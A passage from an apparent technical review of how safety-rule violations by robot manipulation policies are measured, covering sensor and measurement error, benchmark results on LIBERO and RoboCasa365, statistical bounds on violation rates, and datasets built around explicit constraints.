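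The sampling rate is another difficulty. Force violations in LIBERO typically last 50 milliseconds. RH20T's wrist sensor would take five readings in that time, but its joint-torque log, which has a reading every 100 milliseconds, would miss half of these spikes. Neither sensor can measure contact between two objects that the robot isn't holding, such as a vase toppling onto a plate.

Ye and colleagues note that fingertip touch sensors can also show where an object presses and when it is just beginning to slip. Most of RH20T lacks this signal. Video alone shows a slip only after the object has visibly moved.

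Newer datasets of people also record force. In *Hoi!* (2025), seven people operated objects with moving parts, such as doors or drawers, using tools that included a gripper with force and touch sensors. The forces varied substantially from object to object, so a force estimated from a drawer's appearance may be far off. *FACT* (2026) introduces EgoForce, a dataset of about 2,000 hours from 1,000 people, with video, hand movements and calibrated touch forces from sensor gloves. These forces could help set a limit on how hard a robot should squeeze an egg, but they can't show how hard a robot's forearm would hit a shelf, because they come from human hands.

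Simulated forces depend on the chosen stiffness. Fan and colleagues warn that the forces in brief impacts may also be inaccurate, because their physics engine calculates contact only once per step, which smooths out short peaks.

### Objects, obstacles and people

Fan and colleagues list nine signals that their safety rules use and consider how to measure each on a physical robot. Standard equipment provides three directly: joint torque, self-collision and whether the gripper is holding something. Five more need calibration or a model of the scene. The ninth, the movement of nearby objects, needs extra equipment such as motion capture, printed markers or several cameras, because the robot's joint sensors don't detect an object, such as a vase, moving on the table.

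Joint angles show where every part of the arm is, but a collision check also needs the shape and position of obstacles such as a shelf. A depth camera captures only the surfaces facing it, so the recording may miss the back of the shelf and a glass behind a vase. RH20T's eight to ten fixed cameras leave fewer blind spots than DROID's two.

People are missing from most of these data, partly by design. Khazatsky and colleagues wrote DROID's recording procedure to keep the operator out of the cameras' view. A program that detects people in the images would therefore find no violation of a distance rule, even if the operator stood half a metre from the arm, just outside the picture. RH20T includes some attempts in which people helped or obstructed the robot, so an evaluator could estimate distances in those. But the participants knew what the robot was doing and may have moved differently from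 someone who walks into a kitchen without knowing this.

### Clocks, coordinates and deleted pauses

Measurements also need a common clock and a common coordinate system. RH20T contains images at 10 Hz, wrist forces at 100 Hz and touch readings at 200 Hz, each with a timestamp. Fang and colleagues aligned the coordinate systems of the robots and force sensors, zeroed each sensor, and had people check the camera calibration in every scene. In Khazatsky and colleagues' comparison of 13 datasets, only DROID and RH20T have calibrated cameras. Without calibration, a user can see that the hand is near the vase but has to work out the camera's position before measuring the gap.

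When O'Neill and colleagues trained models on Open X-Embodiment, they used seven numbers for every robot's action but did not remove every difference in what those numbers meant across datasets. The numbers could be positions or velocities, absolute or relative, and the axes could point in different directions. A value of 0.2 might mean 20 centimetres from the robot's base in one dataset and 20 centimetres a second in another, so applying one speed limit to both would give a meaningless result for at least one.

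Filtering out idle frames can also remove the evidence needed to check a constraint. The version of DROID used for *MolmoAct2* contains only stretches of at least a second in which the robot keeps moving, so it can't show whether a released cup stayed still while the robot paused.

### Estimating missing signals from video

Computer vision may eventually recover some of the missing signals from video, namely events and their order. A person watching a recording can usually see whether the robot touched raw chicken before it touched a bowl, or whether there is water on the table, and a vision model could probably label many of these too.

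Fan and colleagues tried video labels on an SO-101, a cheap arm with no force or torque sensors. They could score only two of their eight kinds of rule: whether a nearby object visibly moved or tipped, and whether a held object slipped or fell. Of the other six, four needed force or torque readings, a fifth needed a validated collision model of the arm, which the team didn't have, and the tilt rule didn't apply because the packages were sealed. One researcher labelled each attempt once, so the team couldn't measure how often two people would agree. The labels are also only yes or no, so they don't record how far an object moved.

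Software can locate the robot much more precisely than its surroundings. To train a model that predicts movement, Cao and colleagues used the robot's recorded pose and the camera calibration to calculate where seven points on DROID's gripper should appear in each image. They had no recorded positions for the surroundings, so they used a program called CoTracker to follow 25 points from image to image. The program gives each point's path in pixels, which is useful for predicting video but does not give distances in millimetres.

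A stereo camera can supply the missing distance by comparing where a point appears through its two lenses. If the software misjudges that difference by $\Delta d$ pixels, the error in distance is approximately

$$\Delta z \approx \frac{z^2}{f\,b}\,\Delta d$$

where $z$ is the distance to the object, $f$ is the focal length in pixels and $b$ is the gap between the lenses. With an illustrative focal length of 700 pixels and lenses 12 centimetres apart, a one-pixel mistake produces an error of about 12 millimetres at a distance of one metre. At half a metre, the error falls to 3 millimetres, but a camera that close sees less of the table.

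The tracking error is about six millimetres for the UMI gripper and about four for the *XRZero-G0* controllers. Both systems track equipment chosen for tracking, so a shiny vase half hidden behind a robot arm will probably be harder to locate.

Force is even harder to estimate because a soft impact and a hard one can produce almost the same arm path, as in the simulated collisions with a vase. DROID's rows are 67 milliseconds apart, so the arm could hit the vase and stop between two consecutive rows. Sound or a visible crack might help show how hard the impact was, but the arm's movement would not be enough. In *The data gap that's holding back robotics*, Hao-Shu Fang, who created RH20T, argues to Davison that vision alone cannot reveal the physical dynamics of contact.

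### A 10-millimetre error and a 5-millimetre limit

One of Fan and colleagues' rules allows a nearby object to move by less than 5 millimetres. Checking it takes two position measurements, one at the start and one later. If each can be wrong by up to $e$ in any direction, the measured displacement $\hat d$ can differ from the true displacement $d$ by twice as much:

$$|\hat d - d| \le 2e$$

If each position measurement can be off by up to 10 millimetres, a measured displacement of zero could mean a true displacement of up to 20 millimetres. No measurement could therefore show that the robot obeyed the rule, and only a measured displacement above 25 millimetres could prove a violation.

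| Largest error in each position | Definitely within the limit | Undecided | Definitely over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 mm | Never | Measured displacement of 0–25 mm | Above 25 mm |
| 4 mm | Never | 0–13 mm | Above 13 mm |
| 1 mm | Below 3 mm | 3–7 mm | Above 7 mm |

To confirm that an object stayed within the limit, the error has to be less than 2.5 millimetres.

Small displacements are common enough for measurement error to matter. Fan and colleagues' object-movement rule applied to 12,240 LIBERO rollouts, and 9.7% of them violated it. When they raised the limit from 5 to 10 millimetres, another 2.2% of all 14,400 LIBERO rollouts counted as safe. These figures imply that the object moved by between 5 and 10 millimetres in at least a quarter of the violations. An evaluator with a 10-millimetre error could not confirm any of those violations if the measured displacement was below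 25 millimetres, and could not confirm that a rollout followed the rule even if nothing moved.

A calibration mistake that shifts both measurements by the same amount does not affect the measured change. Averaging many images can reduce random errors, and there is usually time to do this because an object that has moved too far in LIBERO typically stays out of place for about two seconds. If the errors along one direction were independent from image to image, with a standard deviation of 10 millimetres, averaging 40 images before the movement and 40 after it would reduce the standard deviation of the measured change to about 2.2 millimetres. However, the errors are unlikely to be independent. If the arm hides the left side of the vase for a whole second, the software may place the vase too far to the right in every image during that second.

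An evaluator who has only video could use a looser rule. With a limit of 5 centimetres and an error of up to 10 millimetres, only displacements measured between 3 and 7 centimetres would be undecided. But Fan and colleagues point out that a 5-centimetre limit no longer distinguishes touching an object from pushing it. Tilt is easier to check. The UMI recordings had an average orientation error of 3.5°, usually small enough to tell a cup tilted by 5° from one tilted by 25°, but not 14° from 16°.

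### What a safe demonstration leaves open

Even perfect measurements would not show which constraints applied. DROID's descriptions include the instruction, building, operator and type of room, but not whether a cup was full or a vase was fragile. Fan and colleagues had to add such information to LIBERO and RoboCasa365 by tagging tasks and objects.

Trajectories alone may not show whether an operator was following a constraint. If a hundred demonstrations never pass over the left side of a table, the operators may have been told to keep the arm away from a laptop there, or they may have had no reason to go left because every cup and shelf was on the right. The trajectories could be identical in both cases. Order is ambiguous in the same way, since an operator who always puts down the fork before the knife may be following a rule or a habit.

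Some researchers try to infer constraints from demonstrations. According to Peng and colleagues, this work often treats demonstrations as evidence of the temporal structure of the desired behaviour. Drawing a conclusion about a forbidden region requires an assumption about what people would do if nothing were forbidden. Let $p$ be the probability, before seeing any data, that a rule forbids the region. Let $q$ be the probability that a person would avoid the region without such a rule. If people always obey the rule and their choices are independent, then after $n$ demonstrations that avoid the region, the probability of the rule is

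$$P(\text{rule}\mid n) = \frac{p}{p+(1-p)\,q^n}$$

Suppose $p$ is 50%, the shortest route crosses the region, and people take that route 80% of the time when no rule forbids it. Then $q$ is 0.2. One detour raises the probability of a rule to 83%, and three raise it to over 99%. If the shortest route never crosses the region, people have no reason to enter it, so $q$ is close to 1 and the probability stays at about 50% however many demonstrations there are.

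The answer depends heavily on $q$, which an unlabelled dataset doesn't contain. If the control device makes the shortest route awkward, people might make the detour 90% of the time even without a rule, and three detours would raise the probability of a rule to only 58%. One operator's demonstrations are also not independent, because the same habit can produce all of them.

Better data can resolve much of this. A team could move the cups and shelves so that the shortest route crosses the region, then record the same task with and without the laptop. If operators go around the region only when the laptop is there, the laptop is probably the reason. The team could also ask operators why they took a detour, or write down the rules before recording starts. The last option takes less work and leaves less to infer.

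Safe demonstrations also don't show exactly where the limits are. If no operator tilts a full cup beyond 9°, the limit could be 10° or 30°. A recorded spill at 22° would show that 22° was too far for that cup and that movement. Datasets rarely label such examples, and DROID includes failed attempts without recording why they failed.

RH20T's operators provided somewhat more information by rating each attempt from 0 to 9. A 0 meant the robot had entered an emergency state, for instance after a hard collision, and a 1 meant an ordinary failure. A researcher could use the zeros to find serious accidents. The ratings from 2 to 9 describe the quality of the attempt, so a successful attempt that knocked over a vase might receive a low score with no record of why.

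Peng and colleagues store a safety label for every rule at every time step of their simulated demonstrations. These labels make clear which rules applied, but they don't replace the measurements, because applying a stricter limit later requires the original distance or angle.

### What driving datasets store

Driving datasets are easier to check after the fact. Many of them, including nuScenes, contain a road map and the tracked positions and sizes of surrounding vehicles and pedestrians. A program can use these to calculate how closely a car followed the one in front, or whether it crossed a lane boundary, even if the people who recorded the drive never planned to test those rules. The distances involved are also larger. A position error of 10 centimetres matters little when checking whether a car kept 20 metres behind a lorry, but with the same error an evaluator would miss almost any mistake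 a robot could make around a vase. Traffic rules are also public, so an evaluator can look up those that applied where the recording took place, whereas there is no equivalent rulebook for which objects a robot may push aside in a kitchen.

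## Safety violations in policies that score well on success

A simulator can supply most of the signals that physical recordings lack, so researchers can test a policy on an ordinary benchmark and then check how it moved. Fan and colleagues did this with 24 policies on LIBERO and RoboCasa365, leaving the tasks and success predicates unchanged. Even the policies that nearly always finished their tasks broke a safety rule in about a fifth to a quarter of rollouts.

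### LIBERO with safety rules added

Eighteen of the policies ran on LIBERO, with 800 rollouts each. Nine ran on 18 single-skill kitchen tasks in RoboCasa365, with 900 rollouts each. Three policies ran on both.

The safety rules fall into eight families. Four concern the scene: the force between the arm and furniture, the force between a held object and furniture, the largest force at any contact, and the movement of nearby objects. Two concern the held object (tilting and slipping), and two concern the robot (joint torque and self-collision). Between three and seven of them apply to any one task. The two furniture rules are unavailable on LIBERO, so the rule about the largest force covers those contacts.

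| Policy on LIBERO | Success | Rollouts without a violation | Unsafe successes, as a share of all rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 69.4% | 77.4% | 10.8% |
| $\pi_0$ | 93.9% | 77.5% | 19.2% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 94.2% | 72.0% | 24.0% |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 96.6% | 77.6% | 21.4% |
| VLA-Adapter | 97.6% | 82.0% | 17.0% |
| MolmoAct2 | 97.9% | 80.9% | 17.5% |

Of the 18 policies, 15 succeeded more than 90% of the time, but each of those 15 was unsafe in 18 to 28% of its rollouts. VLA-Adapter was the safest of the 18. GR00T N1.7 completed far more tasks than OpenVLA but broke safety rules more often.

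Individual tasks show larger gaps. When OpenVLA had to pick up a bowl next to a box of cookies, it succeeded in 19 of 20 attempts, but only 7 of the 20 were free of violations. Most unsafe successes in this suite, LIBERO-Spatial, came from pushing nearby objects, including nearly all of the 47 by $\pi_{0.5}$. In LIBERO-Goal, where the policies averaged 94.7% success but only 68.3% of rollouts were safe, excessive force was usually the larger cause.

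Two rules were never broken. Joint torque stayed below its limit on both benchmarks, and no held object broke the slip rule on LIBERO, the only benchmark where it applies. The slip result may be misleading, because the formula requires a held object to stay no more than 2 centimetres below its "lift baseline". If that baseline is the height of the table, as the name of the underlying signal suggests, a cup could slide 10 centimetres down in a raised gripper without breaking the rule.

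### More success in the kitchens, but no more safety

Violations were more common in RoboCasa365. The last two columns of this table follow from the published rates.

| Policy on RoboCasa365 | Success | Rollouts without a violation | Share of successes that broke a rule | Safe successes, as a share of all rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | 81.9% | 50.1% | 46% | 44% |
| WorldDreamer | 68.3% | 48.9% | 46% | 37% |
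| PRTS | 64.1% | 51.2% | 47% | 34% |
| RLDX-1 | 58.4% | 53.1% | 41% | 34% |
| GR00T N1.6 | 53.6% | 51.0% | 46% | 29% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 47.2% | 40.7% | 56% | 21% |
| GigaWorld-Policy-0.1 | 43.1% | 52.0% | 46% | 23% |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 42.3% | 51.2% | 47% | 23% |
| $\pi_0$ | 32.4% | 44.1% | 38% | 20% |

Contact forces exceeded 200 newtons in 40% of all rollouts. Where the tilt rule applied, robots broke it 47% of the time.

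Xiaomi-Robotics-1 ranks first on success and sixth of nine on safety. Its sixth place doesn't mean much, because its safety rate, measured over 900 rollouts, has a margin of error of about three percentage points, and RLDX-1, which ranks first on safety, leads it by exactly three. The more reliable finding is that Xiaomi-Robotics-1 succeeds nearly twice as often as GigaWorld-Policy-0.1, but about half of the rollouts are safe for both.

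Xiaomi-Robotics-1 might still be the best choice for a kitchen, because it finished 44% of its attempts without breaking a rule, the highest share of any policy. But when it failed, it also broke a rule about two thirds of the time, compared with about half for GigaWorld-Policy-0.1, perhaps because the attempts it failed were the most awkward.

### Rules about order, hygiene and release

Huang and colleagues applied their temporal-logic rules to seven policies: $\pi_0$, $\pi_{0.5}$, GR00T N1.5, GR00T N1.6, RLDX-1, OpenVLA and Cosmos Policy, which builds on a video-prediction model. All seven ran on 40 LIBERO tasks, and all except OpenVLA and Cosmos Policy also ran on 50 RoboCasa365 tasks, including long ones. Each policy attempted each of its tasks 50 times.

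| Category | What the rules require |
|---|---|
| Collision and contact | The robot avoids lasting contact with things it has no need to touch |
| Grasp stability | A held object moves with the gripper until the robot releases it |
| Release stability | A released object settles without rolling or falling |
| Cross-contamination | After touching raw food, the robot touches nothing clean until a cleaning step |
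| Action onset | The robot starts a skill only when conditions are safe, for example when the burner it will put a pan on is free |
| Mechanism | If a door or drawer hits an obstacle, the robot pulls back and returns it to a safe position |
| Containment | Food, liquid or objects being transferred end up in the intended container |
| Enclosure and access | The robot reaches into a cabinet only when it is fully open, and empties a microwave before putting in something else |

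Depending on the policy, 29 to 42% of RoboCasa365 rollouts broke at least one rule, compared with 3 to 27% on LIBERO. Unwanted contact was the most frequent violation on RoboCasa365, partly because the collision rules applied 8 to 19 times per rollout and the release rule only about twice. Relative to how often each rule applied, robots broke the collision, release and action-onset rules at similar rates. Collisions also tended to recur, and a rollout with any collision violations typically had 3 to 4.5 of them.

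Cross-contamination violations lasted longest, because a gripper stays contaminated until it is cleaned. They also averaged 1.15 to 1.96 per opportunity, since a robot that touches raw meat once can then touch several clean things. Huang and colleagues attribute these violations to the benchmark rather than to differences between policies, because the tasks themselves lead the robot into contamination.

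OpenVLA had the highest collision rate on LIBERO, at 0.128 violations per opportunity, while $\pi_0$ and $\pi_{0.5}$ had particular trouble with containment. Training changed the mix of violations more than the total. Across three versions of GR00T N1.5, success rose from 17.8% to 54.7%, but the overall violation rate stayed at about 0.05 per opportunity. The most successful version held objects more steadily than the least successful one (0.025, down from 0.044) but missed the intended container more often (0.082, up from 0.038).

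The share of rollouts with a violation rose from 12% for single-skill tasks to 60% for the longest ones. Longer tasks give robots more opportunities to break a rule, so some increase would occur even if the violation rate per opportunity stayed the same. If robots break a rule at 3% of independent opportunities, a rollout with five opportunities has a 14% chance of a violation and one with 15 has a 37% chance. But the rate per opportunity also rose, from about 3% to 7.5%. In tasks that involved plating and serving food, the rate was higher in successful rollouts (about 10%) than in all rollouts (about 6%), so robots there often reached the goal through unsafe contact.

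When Huang and colleagues added a long list of safety instructions to the prompt of one GR00T N1.5 version, the share of rollouts with a violation fell only from 71.8% to 65.1%, while the success rate fell from 43.9% to 6.9%. They call this experiment exploratory, and its starting figures differ from those they report elsewhere for the same version. The result may reflect the unfamiliar prompt more than the policy's understanding of safety.

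People broke the rules much less often when demonstrating these tasks. On RoboCasa365, they broke 0.73% of the rules that applied to their recordings, while the policies broke 6.6%. Copying unsafe demonstrations can therefore explain only a small part of the policies' violations under these rules. Most of the violations probably arise when a policy drifts into situations that the demonstrators never entered. The comparison also favors the demonstrations, however, because they were all successful attempts.

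### Are more capable policies safer?

The evidence on whether more successful policies are safer looks contradictory. On LIBERO, Huang and colleagues found that more successful policies had fewer violations per opportunity, with a correlation of −0.99. On RoboCasa365, the correlation was +0.66, and they conclude that the most capable policies can be the least safe on complex tasks. But the RoboCasa365 correlation comes from only five policies and is compatible with true values from about −0.5 to almost 1, so the relationship could be positive or negative. The LIBERO correlation comes from only seven policies and may depend heavily on OpenVLA.

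In *ForesightSafety-VLA*, Lyu, Sun and colleagues (2026) found that policies that succeeded more often were also safer. They built hazards into 66 tasks in RoboTwin, a simulator for two-armed robots. Some tasks have a hot pan or a fragile object near the robot's path, others have less room to move, and others require steps in a particular order, such as steadying a container before pouring. OpenVLA-OFT, the best of the four policies with full results, succeeded in 48% of rollouts, and one in eight of those successes was unsafe. ACT, an older behaviour-cloning policy, succeeded in 32%, and three in eight of those successes were unsafe. Over half of ACT's failures also broke a safety rule, compared with 29% of OpenVLA-OFT's.

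Fan and colleagues scored a set of 18,000 rollouts and found a similar pattern, with 58% of failures and 22% of successes breaking a rule. Skill should make some difference, because dropping things and bumping into furniture are unsafe and also make a task harder to finish. But among reasonably competent policies, success rates are a poor guide to which is safer. The most successful policy was also the safest in only two of the five task suites they examined. Success and safety seem to improve together while a policy is learning basic control of the arm, but after that a success score doesn't reward further care.

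Lyu and colleagues also varied the layout, the instruction and the camera images in ten of their scenes. Less space and added hazards reduced safe success the most, and poor images also reduced it considerably. As the images got worse, risk rose before success collapsed, so a robot could still appear to perform well while becoming less safe. Ordinary rewording of the instructions made little difference, as in LIBERO-Plus, but ambiguous or malicious instructions made policies less successful and less safe.

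### When every successful policy breaks a rule

On some tasks, the violations may come from the task or the rule instead of the policy. Fan and colleagues looked at 58 tasks on which at least three policies succeeded, and for each one found the policy whose successes broke rules least often. On 26 tasks, even that policy had some unsafe successes. On four, more than half of its successes were unsafe:

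| Task | Lowest share of unsafe successes for any policy |
|---|---|
| Moving an object from a drawer to the counter (RoboCasa365) | 100% |
| Turning a stove knob (LIBERO-Goal) | 89.5% |
| Moving an object from the counter to a cabinet (RoboCasa365) | 76.7% |
| Pressing the start button on a microwave (RoboCasa365) | 57.1% |

A single task like this can noticeably change a policy's score. The average policy falls 32 percentage points short of full safety on LIBERO-Goal. The suite has ten tasks, so if at least 89.5% of successes at turning the knob are unsafe, that task alone accounts for about 9 of those points.

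The microwave task shows why the cause of a violation is hard to identify. Pressing a real button takes far less than 200 newtons. The policies may be at fault, having all learned from similar demonstrations to jab at the button. The fault may instead be in the simulation, if the button is so stiff that a normal press produces an enormous force, or in the safety rule, if it covers a contact that it should ignore in this task.

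A scripted controller could help separate these possibilities. If it can press the button gently and stay below the limit, the violation is avoidable and the policies are at fault. If even a slow, careful press exceeds the limit, the evaluator should correct the simulation or the rule. Replaying the human demonstrations through the same rules would also help, since a single safe success would show that the task doesn't require a violation.

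### Forces, limits and competing rules

Simulated force is the least reliable of the main signals, and it accounts for many of the violations. To test how much depends on brief spikes, Fan and colleagues counted a force violation only if it lasted at least two consecutive steps (a tenth of a second). This removed 64% of the force violations on LIBERO and 30% on RoboCasa365. Under this stricter count, 10 to 22% of rollouts from the 15 most successful LIBERO policies were still unsafe, and 26 to 46% of RoboCasa365 successes still broke a rule.

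Even a short force spike can be harmful, because a glass can break in a single step. The two-step test shows how sensitive the results are, but not which count is more accurate.

The share of successful rollouts that break a rule also depends on the limits, which are only proxies for harm. This table gives the average share under different limits.

| Limits | LIBERO | RoboCasa365 |
|---|---|---|
| Main limits (200 N, 5 mm, 15°) | 19.6% | 45.9% |
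| Force limit lowered to 100 N | 37.2% | 71.1% |
| Force limit raised to 500 N | 10.5% | 25.5% |
| Nearby objects may move 50 mm | 13.1% | 45.7% |
| Tilt limit raised to 30° | 18.6% | 41.2% |
| Force, movement, tilt and torque limits all raised | 2.4% | 19.0% |

Unsafe successes remain even in the last row, so they don't occur only under strict limits, but their frequency clearly depends on the limits. The order of the policies is moderately stable, though raising the force limit to 500 newtons changed which policy was safest in all five suites. This is unsurprising on LIBERO, where only a few rollouts separate the safest policies.

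Violation rates can differ even more between sets of rules. On single-skill tasks in RoboCasa365, Huang and colleagues found violations in 12% of rollouts, while Fan and colleagues found them in about half. The policies overlap, so much of the gap probably comes from the teams' different contact rules. A figure such as "88% safe" therefore means very little without the rules used to count violations.

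### Forty attempts on a physical arm

Unsafe successes also occur outside simulation. Fan and colleagues fine-tuned SmolVLA, a small VLA, on 200 demonstrations to control the SO-101, the cheap arm whose attempts they scored from video. The robot had to pick up one of four packages from a cluttered table and put it in a box, with ten attempts per package.

The policy succeeded in 26 of 40 attempts but broke a rule in four of those successes. In all four, the package slipped or fell before the intended release and still landed in the box. In one of them, the robot also moved something else on the table. In four more attempts, the robot moved a nearby object but failed at the task, so a count of unsafe successes would leave them out.

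Four out of 26 is 15%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 6 to 34%. The test covered only one policy on one arm. It is good evidence that a run on real hardware can be labeled a success even though the robot dropped an object, but it can't confirm the rates measured in simulation. It also adds to the doubt about the simulated slip rule, which found no violations on LIBERO, because slipping was the main problem on the physical arm.

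### Which attempts to count

The denominator of a violation rate can be all rollouts, successful rollouts, rollouts in which the robot engaged with the task, or opportunities to break a rule. Suppose a robot makes 100 attempts to put a cup on a shelf. It succeeds in 50 and never touches anything in 30. It lets the cup slip in 21 attempts, 10 of which still succeed. Because it often tries again within an attempt, it makes 200 grasps in total and lets the cup slip 28 times.

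| Denominator | Rate | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| All rollouts | 21 of 100, or 21% | How often does running this robot lead to a violation? |
| Successful rollouts | 10 of 50, or 20% | How often does a reported success hide a violation? |
| Rollouts with engagement | 21 of 70, or 30% | How often does the robot break a rule when it actually tries? |
| Triggering events | 28 of 200, or 0.14 per grasp | How reliably does it handle each grasp? |

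Unsafe successes can also be reported as a share of all rollouts, which is 10% here. Policies that rarely succeed look safer by this measure. On RoboCasa365, $\pi_0$ has the lowest share, at 12.3%, but it broke a rule in 56% of its rollouts.

A safety rate computed over all rollouts can make a policy look safer than it is, because it includes rollouts in which the robot does nothing relevant. The untuned policies that Peng and colleagues tested looked safe in 78 to 83% of all rollouts, but they broke a rule in 30 to 54% of the rollouts in which they engaged with the task. For example, if 80 of 100 rollouts are safe but the robot touches nothing relevant in 45 of those 80, then all 20 violations come from the other 55 rollouts, a violation rate of 36%.

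Inactivity hardly affects the safety rates in Fan and colleagues' tables. Excluding rollouts in which the robot never made contact changed each policy's safety rate by at most 3.8 percentage points on every suite. However, their test for engagement is loose, because touching the table counts as contact.

Counting violations per event makes short and long tasks easier to compare, but it can hide the extra violations a clumsy robot causes by retrying. If one robot grasps a cup once and another needs ten tries, and both let it slip in 10% of grasps, the second robot will drop ten times as many cups. Huang and colleagues found that policies with more triggering events per rollout tended to succeed less often, because struggling robots kept retrying grasps and bumping into things. The rate per rollout matters more to the owner of the cups, while the rate per grasp is more useful to an engineer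 trying to improve the grasp.

None of these rates includes near-misses. Lyu and colleagues add a warning zone around each limit and record how long the robot stays inside it. In one attempt to lift a pot, the robot completed the task and crossed a limit only briefly, but it spent 62% of the time too close to a hazard, mostly near a hot area and the edge of the permitted space. The result would be the same in a yes-or-no count if the robot had crossed a limit once, briefly, and stayed far from every hazard the rest of the time.

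### How many safe rollouts are enough

A policy that breaks no rule in a test may still break one later. If every rollout independently has a probability $p$ of a violation, the chance of seeing none in $n$ rollouts is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

| Rollouts without a violation | 95% upper bound on the violation rate |
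|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 200 | 1.5% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

The 20 rollouts that a LIBERO task received therefore can't rule out a violation rate of one in eight, even if none of them contains a violation. Under the same condition, the 200 rollouts for a whole suite show only that the rate is below 1.5%. To show that it is below 0.1%, an evaluator needs about 3,000 rollouts without a violation, or about 4,700 if one occurs. At one minute per attempt, including the reset, 3,000 rollouts would take a physical robot 50 hours. Even a rate of 0.1% may be too high, since a household robot that picks things up 100 times a day would commit a violation about every ten days.

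These bounds assume independent rollouts, but 200 rollouts on a LIBERO suite are 20 attempts at each of ten tasks. If the evaluator wants to draw conclusions about other tasks, attempts at the same task partly repeat the same information. With $m$ attempts per task and a correlation of $r$ between them, the effective number of rollouts is roughly

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\,r}$$

With a correlation of 0.1, 200 rollouts are equivalent to about 69 independent ones, and the upper bound on the violation rate rises from 1.5% to 4.3%. Testing more tasks and kitchens would help more than repeating the same ones.

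Comparing two policies also takes many rollouts. If one is safe 80% of the time and the other 82%, an evaluator would need about 6,000 independent rollouts of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Using the same starting positions for both policies can reduce that number, but a ranking based on 800 or 900 rollouts will often put such policies in the wrong order.

### Testing for rare hazards

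Ordinary tests are a slow way to study accidents that require an unusual scene. Suppose a vase stands in the arm's path in one of every 500 attempts at a household task, and the robot hits it in 20% of those cases. The overall collision rate is then 0.04%, so there is only about an 8% chance of seeing a collision in 200 ordinary rollouts.

If the evaluator puts a vase in the robot's path in every rollout, 200 rollouts should produce about 40 collisions, enough to estimate the 20% rate to within about six percentage points. The evaluator can then move the vase to find out how much clearance the robot needs. This is the reason to build hazards into a benchmark, as Lyu and colleagues did.

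Some hazards depend on what an object is. Heating soup in a microwave is safe, but the same movements with a metal tin are dangerous. A robot could place the tin gently in the microwave without breaking any rule about force or distance. *HazardArena* (Fan et al., 2026) tests such semantic hazards in its own simulated "twin" scenes. Matched scenes can show whether a policy responds to what an object is, because the movement needed can stay the same.

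The rates from staged scenes are much higher than those in ordinary use, and converting one into the other requires knowing how often each kind of scene occurs:

$$P(\text{violation}) = \sum_h P(h)\,P(\text{violation}\mid h)$$

Here, $h$ is a kind of scene, such as one with a vase in the way. A staged test measures $P(\text{violation}\mid h)$, but the evaluator chooses how often the scene appears. If a vase is in the way once in 50 attempts instead of once in 500, the same robot will have ten times as many collisions with it.

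The ranking of two policies can depend on this choice. Suppose policy A hits the vase in 10% of vase scenes and touches the hot pan in 30% of pan scenes, while policy B's rates are 20% and 10%. In a benchmark with equal numbers of both scenes, A breaks a rule 20% of the time and B 15%, so B looks safer. In a home where vase scenes are nine times as common as pan scenes, the rates are 12% for A and 19% for B, which reverses the ranking. Finding out which mix of scenes is typical requires recording robots in ordinary use and counting how often each hazard appears.

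## Datasets built around explicit constraints

Staging hazards makes violations easier to find in a test. Dataset builders can apply the same idea to training by writing down a constraint and then generating trajectories that satisfy it. Policies trained on such data usually become safer, but they still break rules in a large share of their attempts.

### Three formulas and one obstacle

*Logically Constrained Robotics Transformers for Enhanced Perception-Action Planning* (Kapoor, Vemprala and Kapoor, 2024) describes an early example, a dataset of 20,000 trajectories of a simulated robot moving across a two-dimensional space with several target regions and one obstacle. A solver calculated each trajectory from the robot's dynamics, the limits on its actions and a formula in signal temporal logic (STL) that the path had to satisfy, so each trajectory is paired with a constraint.

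The dataset uses only three formulas. Two require the robot to avoid the obstacle. The third only requires it to visit two regions in order, so a robot could drive through the obstacle without violating it. The first formula also has a gap as printed. In outline, it reads:

$$A\,\vee\,B\,\wedge\,C\,\wedge\,D$$

Here, $A$ means reaching region 1 in the first ten steps, $B$ reaching region 2 in the next ten, $C$ reaching region 3 in the last ten, and $D$ avoiding the obstacle throughout. The formula has no brackets around $A$ and $B$, and "and" conventionally binds more tightly than "or", so a robot that reaches region 1 in the first ten steps satisfies the formula as written even if it then hits the obstacle. Kapoor and colleagues label the formula as a choice between regions combined with avoidance, so they probably meant to group the first two terms, and their software may have done so.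 Such details matter in this kind of dataset because the formula is used both to select the training data and to score the results.

PASTEL extends PACT, an earlier model that predicts a robot's next state and action from the previous ones. PASTEL also receives the formula as text, which a language encoder turns into a vector that is attached to every time step. The training loss compares the predicted states and actions with the solver's, and adds a term that keeps the model's internal output similar to the encoded formula. No term measures whether the predicted trajectory satisfies the formula.

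The researchers then generated 100 trajectories per formula from random starting points.

| Formula | PACT | PASTEL | Gain in percentage points | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach region 1 or region 2, then region 3, and avoid the obstacle | 14% | 26% | 12 | 85.7% |
| Reach region 1, stay there for ten steps, and avoid the obstacle | 41% | 75% | 34 | 82.9% |
| Reach region 1, then region 2 | 46% | 71% | 25 | 54.3% |

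The abstract reports "74.3 % higher specification satisfaction", which is the mean of the three relative gains. The mean absolute gain is 23.7 percentage points. The relative gain is largest for the first formula, which PASTEL still failed to satisfy about three times out of four.

PACT trained on the same trajectories but apparently never received the formulas, so its input didn't indicate which of the three tasks to perform. Its three scores add up to 101%, roughly what a model would get if it picked one task at random each time and always completed it. Much of PASTEL's gain may therefore come from having the task identified in its input. A baseline that received a plain label such as "task 2" would have tested whether the formula's content helped. The scores also don't distinguish trajectories that hit the obstacle from those that missed a target region.

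Kapoor and colleagues changed the formulas after training and found that satisfaction fell when the regions in the text differed from those in the training data, but they don't report by how much. With one obstacle and three formulas, the model had little opportunity to learn how the numbers in a formula relate to places.

### Routes from a motion planner

*LIBERO-Safety* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea on a much larger scale to a simulated arm with cameras. Each task file lists constraints alongside the goal. For example, neither the arm nor the bowl it carries may touch a perfume bottle, and the gripper must not press on a person's hand with more than a set force.

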